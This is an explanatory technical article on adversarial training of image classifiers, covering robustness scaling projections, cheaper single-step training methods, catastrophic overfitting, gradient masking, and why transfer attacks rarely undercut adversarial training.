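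A cluster of 25,000 GPUs, each performing about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second in total. The assumed speed per GPU is close to the top speed of an NVIDIA H100 in the number format that Bartoldson and colleagues chose. The cluster would need nearly 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,000 years, for this computation. Faster chips would shorten the time but wouldn't change the number of operations, which is about 700 million times what the best model used.

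An extrapolation this long deserves caution. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three forms of the law and found that they led to similar conclusions, but their predictions diverge at large scale. For 10²⁵ operations and images from one of the better generators, the predicted losses correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic form has no floor on the loss. The form that allows for overfitting to imperfect images has a higher floor than the main law, so it limits accuracy with perfect images to 87% rather than 90%.

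### Images that no longer match their labels

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. The three people then classified the originals.

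On average, people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 got 44% right. If people also classified correctly all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The projection uses this figure as the human level, and it is very close to the main law's ceiling.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants recognised the labelled object, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had added features of another animal or object to the picture. The rest were hard to recognise as anything. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

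The finding that a budget of 8/255 can change what a person sees in a CIFAR-10 image seems solid, but the numbers are less so:

- All three people belonged to the research team and knew the dataset well. Three is also too few to say much about human performance in general.
- Nobody tested people on the 7,371 images that the model got right, so 90.46% is closer to an upper estimate.
- The attack targeted the network. A person facing images designed to fool people might do worse, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness.
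- The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, somewhat less than the "roughly 10%" that the paper gives for images whose label no longer fits. The larger figure is the average human error rate, which includes mistakes on images that the team counted as valid.

The close match between the human score and the law's ceiling is therefore weak support for either. The study does establish that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. Some of the compute in adversarial training may also go into teaching the model the wrong answer, since Bartoldson and colleagues found a case where the ten-step training attack made a horse look partly like a dog.

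### How well do such projections hold up?

An earlier projection was even more pessimistic. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and trained some of the models with a million synthetic images. The best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute followed this curve:

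$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute raises accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that extra compute helps much less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. They took the growth rates for ordinary training from earlier research instead of running a matching set of models. They also fell short of published results, reaching 59.92% with their copy of one leading recipe, for which the original paper reported 63.58%.

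Later results beat this curve easily. A scaling law describes a particular training recipe, and a better recipe can make it obsolete within months. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model used perhaps 30 times as much compute as the largest runs in the earlier study and scored more than 13 points higher, while the curve predicts a gain of about 2. Most of the difference came from using hundreds of millions of new images. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noticed that models trained with synthetic data scaled better.

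The 2024 projection has held up better so far. Bartoldson and colleagues' model still leads the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench. Bunzel lists 75.28% for the most robust model, but that figure is for MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network. An attack adapted to that operation cut the figure to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best RobustBench entry is at 42.66%.

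The highest figure for CIFAR-10 outside the leaderboard comes from Wu and colleagues, who reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy with a large vision transformer. They also got there through scale:

| Network | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base transformer | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| Large transformer | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| Base transformer | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| Large transformer | 10,000 | 74.97% |

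If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the last model processed 500 million images, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. So a different type of network gained 1.3 points at a broadly similar scale, which is real progress but leaves most of the distance to 90%. Wu and colleagues also tested the final version of each model without stopping early, which suggests that robust overfitting is much less of a problem when synthetic images are plentiful.

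*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) also studied scale, but its attacks were visible changes such as geometric masks, image corruptions and artistic styles, rather than worst-case changes within a small budget. It tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks' success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 for every tenfold increase in model size. These two effects overlap because the larger models tended to have more training data.

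For text, the trend may be more favourable. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed data on adversarially trained text classifiers from Pythia, a family of open language models. The compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grows faster than that, so the defence takes a smaller share of the total as models get larger. However, Canale's target is a fixed success rate for particular attacks, which is much easier to reach than robustness to every change within a budget.

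None of these results overturns the 2024 projection, and members of the same laboratory still stand by its practical message. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness on CIFAR-10 as unsolved and cites the scaling study as evidence that simply enlarging current methods is highly inefficient. The researchers instead tested giving a model more computation when it answers. For a model that reads images and reasons in text, longer reasoning added little robustness until they adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes images. It then helped significantly, so the extra computation added to adversarial training but couldn't replace it.

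## What happens when the training attack is made cheaper?

The multi-step attack takes up most of the compute in adversarial training, so the obvious way to save compute is to take a single step instead. Measured by forward and backward passes, an update with a one-step attack takes 5 units of work, compared with 23 for a ten-step attack and 3 for an ordinary update. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues used single-step attacks to train an ImageNet classifier, and it resisted such attacks well. A year later, a team that included Kurakin and Goodfellow found that much of this robustness was only apparent.

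### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Single-step training lowers the loss on the images that a single-step attack produces. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that a network can reach a low loss in two very different ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. Or its loss surface can bend sharply around each image, so that the gradient points in a poor direction and the single step lands on a nearly harmless image. If x₁ is the image that the single-step attack produces, the two cases are:

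$$\text{robust:}\quad L(x_1) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx 0$$

$$\text{not robust:}\quad L(x_1) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

Training only measures L(x₁), which can be equally low in both cases. Researchers call the bent surface an example of gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't lead attacks to the harmful inputs that still exist nearby. A multi-step attack is more likely to find these inputs because it can follow the surface as it bends.

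To test for masking, Tramèr and colleagues compared Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3 with an ordinary network of the same design. On 1,000 test images, a single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on the ordinary network, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients on average, so a flat loss surface doesn't explain why the single-step attack failed.

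They then measured error rates on 10,000 ImageNet test images with a budget of 16/256. Their single-step attack was a variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, transferred from an Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
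| Random step, then single step, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |

After adversarial training, a single-step attack caused more errors when it was computed on a different network than when it was computed on the target itself. The white-box version raised the error rate less than 5 percentage points above the rate on clean images, which on its own would suggest that adversarial training had almost solved the problem. An attacker who has the target's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the stronger transfer attack was a sign that the target's gradients were misleading.

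The attack in the fourth row spends half its budget on a random move before it computes the gradient:

$$x' = x + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(\text{random noise}), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,s(x')$$

Here s(x′) is the sign pattern that the single-step attack computes at x′. The random move takes the image out of the small region where the surface bends most sharply. It raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the attack still computed only one gradient. This attack was also more effective than the one with two gradient steps, so for this network a random first step was more useful than one that followed the gradient. An Inception ResNet v2 trained in the same way showed a milder version of the problem, with error rates of 21.4% under the single-step attack, 37.5% with the random step and 41.6% with two gradient steps.

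Single-step images made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weaker against other networks. They gave an ordinary Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for images made on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker images, as well as teaching the network to resist it.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Gradient masking can arise because the network in training also determines how strong the attack is. Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates each batch's adversarial examples from either the current network or another network whose weights are fixed. Training the current network cannot weaken the examples from a fixed one. A developer can also compute the fixed networks' gradients once for the whole training set, so an average batch takes less computation than in ordinary single-step adversarial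 training. However, Inception v3 took 280 passes through the data to converge instead of 187.

The researchers tested the trained networks with 20 transfer attacks built on three networks that had played no part in training. For the Inception ResNet v2, the highest error rate under any of these attacks fell from 34.5% with ordinary single-step training to 27.0%, while the error rate on clean images rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%. The method did not make networks robust to white-box attacks. Multi-step attacks and the random-step attack caused about as many errors as before.

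The Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences against transfer attacks, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images. Most of the final entries built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but one attack cut its accuracy to 11.8%. Another defence kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every attack, the best worst-case result in the competition.

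Tramèr and colleagues also proved that if a network resists attacks from the fixed networks, its error on a future transfer attack is bounded, provided that the new attack is not much stronger on average. A later transfer attack did not meet that condition. In a note added in April 2020, they reported that it had reduced the accuracy of their best ImageNet model to 22% at 16/255, compared with 73% under the strongest of their original 20 attacks. They added that multi-step adversarial training, which other researchers had since scaled to ImageNet, superseded their results. Their models are still common test targets for new transfer attacks.

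### "Free" training

Another way to reduce the cost is to keep attacking with the current network's gradients but get those gradients almost for nothing. An ordinary update already includes a backward pass for the weight gradients. Continuing it to the pixels takes little extra work and gives the gradient that an attack needs. *Adversarial Training for Free!* uses this single backward pass for both purposes:

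$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

The learning rate is τ, and "clip" is the same projection as in PGD. One pass updates the perturbation δ only once, which would make the attack weak, so the program trains on each batch m times in a row. This lets δ build up while the weights change. To keep the total work constant, the program goes through the data only 1/m as many times. The attack on each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one.

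On CIFAR-10 with a large WideResNet, the results looked as good as those of full adversarial training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD with 10 restarts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

Raising m, the number of repeats, strengthens the attack, but the network trains on less varied data in the same number of updates. Clean accuracy fell steadily as m rose, and robust accuracy stopped improving after m = 8.

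On ImageNet, free training of a ResNet-50 took about two days on four P100 GPUs and gave 43% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2/255. It compared less favourably with multi-step training here. At 4/255, free training gave 31.8% robust accuracy in 3,016 minutes, while PGD training with only two steps gave 36.3% in 10,435 minutes. Free training of a much deeper ResNet-152 reached 36.0%. This took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the ResNet-50, which is still less time than two-step PGD on the smaller network, but the deeper network also takes more computation to run after training.

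### "Fast" training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training works mainly because each attack starts from a perturbation other than zero. They returned to plain FGSM training and changed only the starting point:

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_0),y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

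Wong and colleagues set the step size α to 1.25ε, or 10/255 for a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier tried training with their own random-step attack on MNIST. Their network classified more than 90% of images correctly under that attack but only 18% under 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and their own to the step size and to choosing starting points from the whole allowed range.

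They combined the attack with two general techniques for fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and lower-precision arithmetic where possible. On one consumer GPU, a ResNet-18 reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 43% at 2/255 in 12 hours on four such GPUs, while free training took 52 hours for about the same result.

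The general techniques account for most of the reduction in training time on CIFAR-10. Seven-step PGD with the same techniques also reached 45%, in 17.5 minutes, so switching to the faster attack sped up training by a factor of 2.8. The original PGD code took about 83 hours on the same GPU, with a larger network and many more passes through the data.

Reaching 45% is also a lower target than full adversarial training can meet. In longer runs, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

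| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

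The paper's own figures show a gap of 4.6 percentage points between fast training and PGD training, although it describes fast training as just as effective. Both lower-compute methods matched the 45.8% usually quoted for PGD at the time, which came from the original 2017 model.

The robustness that fast training provides is real. Wong and colleagues tested small MNIST networks with an exact method that proves whether any allowed change can fool the network, so masked gradients can't distort the result. At a budget of 0.1, the method proved that no allowed change could fool the FGSM-trained network on 96.8% of test images, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

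### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses, often within one pass through the data, while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. In one run from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had reached the state that Tramèr and colleagues described, with a low training loss and a masked gradient.

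Unlike robust overfitting, which is gradual and also affects multi-step training, catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on the training images too. A developer can detect it by regularly running a multi-step attack on a few images, and stop training at the first sharp drop in robustness. In the table, however, the early-stopped FGSM network had only 71% clean accuracy and was less robust than the others.

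The attack used to check robustness during training has to be strong enough to detect a collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every few dozen batches during a collapse. As accuracy under ten-step PGD fell towards zero, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%. Anyone monitoring training with the weaker attack would have concluded that the network was becoming more robust.

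A random starting point raises the budget at which FGSM training collapses but doesn't prevent the collapse. With random starts, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could train on CIFAR-10 at budgets of up to 9/255, compared with 6/255 for plain FGSM, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a different single-step attack and describes it as overfitting to whichever weak attack the developer uses.

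ImageNet results are less clear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM training at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but training with random starts collapsed at 6/255 after three passes through the data. This reverses the pattern on CIFAR-10, and they lacked the resources to repeat the runs to check it.

### Why does robustness collapse?

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. Without a random start, FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing PGD to produce only changes of exactly ±ε. The resulting network was as robust as one trained with normal PGD (50.6% versus 50.5%), so greater variety doesn't explain why random starts help.

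They proposed instead that random starts help because they make the average perturbation smaller. A random start followed by a step and a clip leaves many pixel values short of the limit. For d pixel values, the average overall length of the perturbation is at most:

$$\sqrt{d}\;\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, FGSM with a random start produces perturbations about as long as those from plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. If length is what matters, plain FGSM with the 7/255 step should work about as well, and it did, reaching 45.35% robust accuracy compared with 45.60% for random starts. Plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 reached only 36.35%, even with early stopping.

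Shorter steps help because FGSM assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, which is more accurate close to the image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this assumption by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine similarity between them fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. They found the same drop in a network with one layer of four filters, where it happened because one filter had become an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small changes. When they set that filter to zero, the similarity rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filter in deeper networks.

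This explains what happens to the loss surface but not why training leads there. Three more recent papers offer different answers.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, start from the observation that collapse is common under an ℓ∞ limit but not under an ℓ2 limit. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, even where the gradient is almost zero. This matters most when the gradient is concentrated in a few values. They measure concentration with a quantity borrowed from physics:

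$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \frac{\big(\sum_i |g_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. PR₁ equals d if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. The cosine similarity between the FGSM step and the gradient is √(PR₁/d). For a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, a PR₁ of 300 gives a similarity of only 0.31. Mehouachi and Jabari argue that collapse occurs when gradients are concentrated and the step does not account for it.

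Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data and the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of to the rest of the image. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak pattern for each class, which the network can use to identify the right answer. After a collapse, networks classified attacked training images at least as accurately as unaltered ones, which fits this account.

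In Pan's experiment, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept its robustness at 44–46% over the same batches. Pan then measured the training loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. For pairs of weights saved after the collapse, robustness fell by 69–77% along this line, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. Gradient descent follows the training loss, so it barely pushes the weights back once they start to drift.

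This is good evidence for why a collapsed network doesn't recover, but weaker evidence for why it collapses. Pan's theory treats the drift as random noise that averages out, but by Pan's own account, the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction, which eventually shifts the average too. The bent loss surface, the concentrated gradients and the class patterns could each cause that direction, and they may be different views of the same process.

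### Fixes for the collapse

*SORA* sorts the fixes by whether they add randomness, add a penalty to the loss or adapt the attack's step size. Methods that add randomness need almost no extra computation. N-FGSM, for example, uses larger random starts and skips the clipping step.

The best-known penalty is GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion. It directly penalises differences in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point x + η:

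$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255. But it requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training take about three times as long as plain FGSM and cancels most of the time saved.

The newer explanations led to their own fixes:

- Mehouachi and Jabari change the shape of the step. When the gradient is concentrated, their attack moves pixel values with small gradients by less than the full amount. No added noise or penalty is necessary.
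- Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned collapsed networks on unaltered images, which helped only briefly before the collapse returned. Penalising weights that lie far from their layer's average kept training stable.
- Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value.

Pan's reset threshold has to be about right. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, and in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 detected the collapse in time, and the network finished at 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the network finished at 7.94%. Resets can't rescue plain FGSM training, so Pan combines them with two penalties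 on differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

### How much robustness does cheap training give up?

These methods are hard to compare when each paper uses its own network and schedule. For their benchmark, Pan and Yao train a ResNet-18 or a close variant with each method, for the same number of epochs and without extra data. They keep the weights that do best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, which is why even plain FGSM training scores above zero. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with Pan's later result under the same protocol in the last row.

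| Method | Main idea | Minutes on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | Multi-step attack | 117 | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Plain FGSM | Single step | 33 | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| Fast training | Random start | 32 | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| Free training | Shared backward pass | 33 | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| N-FGSM | Larger random start, no clip | 32 | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
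| GradAlign | Penalty on misaligned gradients | 94 | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| NuAT | Penalty on differences in output | 49 | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | Removal of label information | 43 | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | Output penalties and resets | 63 | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

The original fast and free methods lose 6 to 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The best recent methods lose half a point or less, and LIET does so in 37% of the time PGD takes. PGD with averaged weights, in the first row, is the fair baseline because the faster methods also use averaging. Many of them easily beat PGD without averaging, which Pan and Yao list at 44.33%.

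Pan's small lead over PGD on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence that a single-step method can be more robust, because Pan tuned the penalty strengths for each dataset but took the PGD figures unchanged from the benchmark. The resets also do little to explain the lead, since they never occurred on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

Training with an attack that takes less compute can reduce clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, LIET is almost as robust as PGD, but it classifies 50.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.6% for PGD. On TinyImageNet, the figures are 44.8% for LIET and 48.1% for PGD.

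Methods that use less compute are also less reliable. Across three runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 5.3 percentage points for fast training and 0.15 for PGD. NuAT is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but among the worst on the two harder datasets. Pan's method collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four with them, but four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. One collapsed run kept a high accuracy under PGD on the held-out images while its robustness on the test images disappeared, so no check during training would have caught it. A developer who uses these methods therefore still has to spend compute on a strong test at the end, and sometimes on a second training run.

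The gap is also wider at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.2% robust accuracy for fast training with early stopping and 30.7% for ten-step PGD. The similar results at 8/255 come from small networks trained only on the original images. The benchmark doesn't test whether a single attack step would be enough at the scale of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model.

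## What does it mean for a transfer attack to bypass adversarial training?

Papers that introduce a transfer attack often report that it bypasses adversarial training. This claim is usually weaker than it sounds when the model was fully trained against a multi-step attack. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if no allowed change can fool the model, and those changes already include any built on another model.

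### Why transfer can't beat the worst case

Take a target model f, an image x with label y, and the set S(x) of altered images that the threat model allows. An attacker builds an altered image on some surrogate and submits it to the target. If this image, written x_tr, lies in S(x), then it is one of the candidates in the search for the worst case, so:

$$\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_{\text{tr}})\neq y\big] \;\le\; \max_{x'\in S(x)} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x')\neq y\big]$$

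The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Averaging both sides over the test images gives:

$$\text{transfer error} \;\le\; \text{worst-case error} \;=\; 1-\text{robust accuracy}$$

The argument doesn't depend on the surrogate or the attack algorithm, so a better transfer attack can bring the left side of the inequality closer to the right side but never above it.

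Suppose that a test set has 100 images and that some allowed change can fool the model on 44 of them, so robust accuracy is 56%. If a transfer attack fools the model on 3 images, those 3 are among the 44, and robust accuracy is still 56%. If a transfer attack fools the model on 50 images, then 44 was an underestimate of the worst case, and robust accuracy is at most 50%.

In practice, the figure of 44 comes from a white-box attack, which may have missed some images. Even the attack that fools the model on only 3 images could then add to the total, if one of the 3 is not among the 44. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends counting image by image, so that an image counts as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. With one new image, the total rises to 45.

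Measured transfer rates are usually well below white-box rates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers at 4/255. White-box PGD fooled them on 14.2% to 42.0% of images, while PGD examples made on one classifier fooled another on 1.4% to 13.6%.

The comparison works only if both rates refer to the same images. A fooling rate leaves out examples that failed on the surrogate, so it can exceed the target's worst-case error even though the attack's error rate over all the images can't. Suppose the target's worst-case error is 44%. If an attack fools the surrogate on 4 of the 100 images and 3 of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is 75%. Errors on unaltered images can also inflate a result. If the target already misclassifies 15 of the 100 images, a transfer attack that does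 nothing has an error rate of 15%. Wang and colleagues avoid this inflation by testing only on images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

"Bypass" can describe four different results, with different consequences for the defence:

| What the transfer attack did | What follows for the defence |
|---|---|
| Fooled the model on images already counted as lost | The measured robust accuracy stands |
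| Fooled the model on images that the white-box test had missed | The measured robust accuracy was too high |
| Made a change outside the allowed set | The claim stands but doesn't cover this attack |
| Fooled a model trained only against a weak attack | Full adversarial training remains untested |

### Errors already counted

The example model's robust accuracy of 56% means that it can fail on 44 of the 100 images. A transfer attack with a 10% success rate would find fewer than a quarter of these known failures, so it would be no evidence against adversarial training.

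The result still matters to a developer who keeps the weights secret, hoping for added protection. The attack that fooled the model on 3 images failed on the other 41 vulnerable ones because the weights were secret. A better transfer attack might fool the model on some of those 41, but no attack within the budget can succeed on the remaining 56. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the other way around.

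### A flawed white-box test

White-box attackers can also build examples on a surrogate, so they should succeed at least as often as attackers without the weights. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), if black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, the target is probably masking its gradients. The single-step ImageNet model is one example, since it made more errors under a transferred attack than under a white-box attack.

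Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the threat models in the original papers.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, shows how the diagnostic works. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, an attack has no gradient to follow back to the pixels. The defence's designers combined it with adversarial training and wrote a white-box attack for it. The model kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack, at a budget of about 8/255. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced its accuracy further, to 67%.

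By the inequality, the true robust accuracy was at most 67%, so the 80% figure was too high. Athalye and colleagues then repaired the white-box attack by running the real encoding in the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, which restores a usable gradient. The repaired attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which meant the transfer attack had exposed the flaw but only about a quarter of the overestimate.

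The corrected figure is well below the 47% that they list for adversarial training without the encoding. Training against the weak special attack left the model less robust than standard adversarial training would have. Without adversarial training, the accuracy of the model with the encoding fell from a claimed 50% to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues list three other warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
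- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

Every gradient-masking defence the researchers knew of showed at least one of the four signs. Standard PGD adversarial training showed none of them, and the researchers could not reduce its accuracy below what its designers had claimed.

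When a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the model's gradients may be masked, or the white-box attack may have stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer rises, and examining the images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. In either case, the published robust accuracy was too high, and the remedy is a better white-box attack. Further training on the transferred examples would not fix the flawed test.

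### Changes outside the allowed set

The inequality doesn't apply to attacks that make larger changes than the threat model allows, or changes of another kind. Carlini and colleagues consider such attacks useful research but "not a break of the defense", because the defence's designers never claimed it would resist them.

The perturbation budget is the easiest limit to overlook. Wang and colleagues note that papers on transfer attacks often use 16/255, four times the usual 4/255 for robust ImageNet models. Changes that large can damage the picture, so different models may fail on it without sharing a weakness. Against undefended models, the strongest attack in their comparison succeeded 71.9% of the time on average at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255.

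An attacker can also keep the change small by a different measure. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of all the changes to an image, so it allows an attacker to alter a few pixel values drastically. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and another against ℓ1 changes with a total of up to 2,000/255. That total is enough to switch about eight of the 3,072 values from one extreme to the other. They trained a third network on whichever of the two attacks gave the higher loss for each image. All the attacks in the table ran directly on the network under test, without a surrogate:

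| Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ1 attacks | Under the worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Against both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against ℓ∞ changes gave some protection from ℓ1 changes, but far less than training against ℓ1 changes directly. The same network's accuracy was even lower, at 8.7%, when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ noise and a small rotation and shift of the image.

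Training against both limits gave the best overall result, though the network did slightly worse against each attack than the specialist network for that attack. It also takes more compute, because each additional kind of change needs its own attack during training. Tramèr and Boneh used ten attack steps for ℓ∞ and twenty for ℓ1. By the count used earlier for full adversarial training, that comes to at least 63 units per update, or 21 times as much compute as ordinary training.

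Even this doesn't cover an attacker who combines the two kinds. Tramèr and Boneh trained another network against both ℓ∞ noise and rotations, and it kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could use only one of them. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise.

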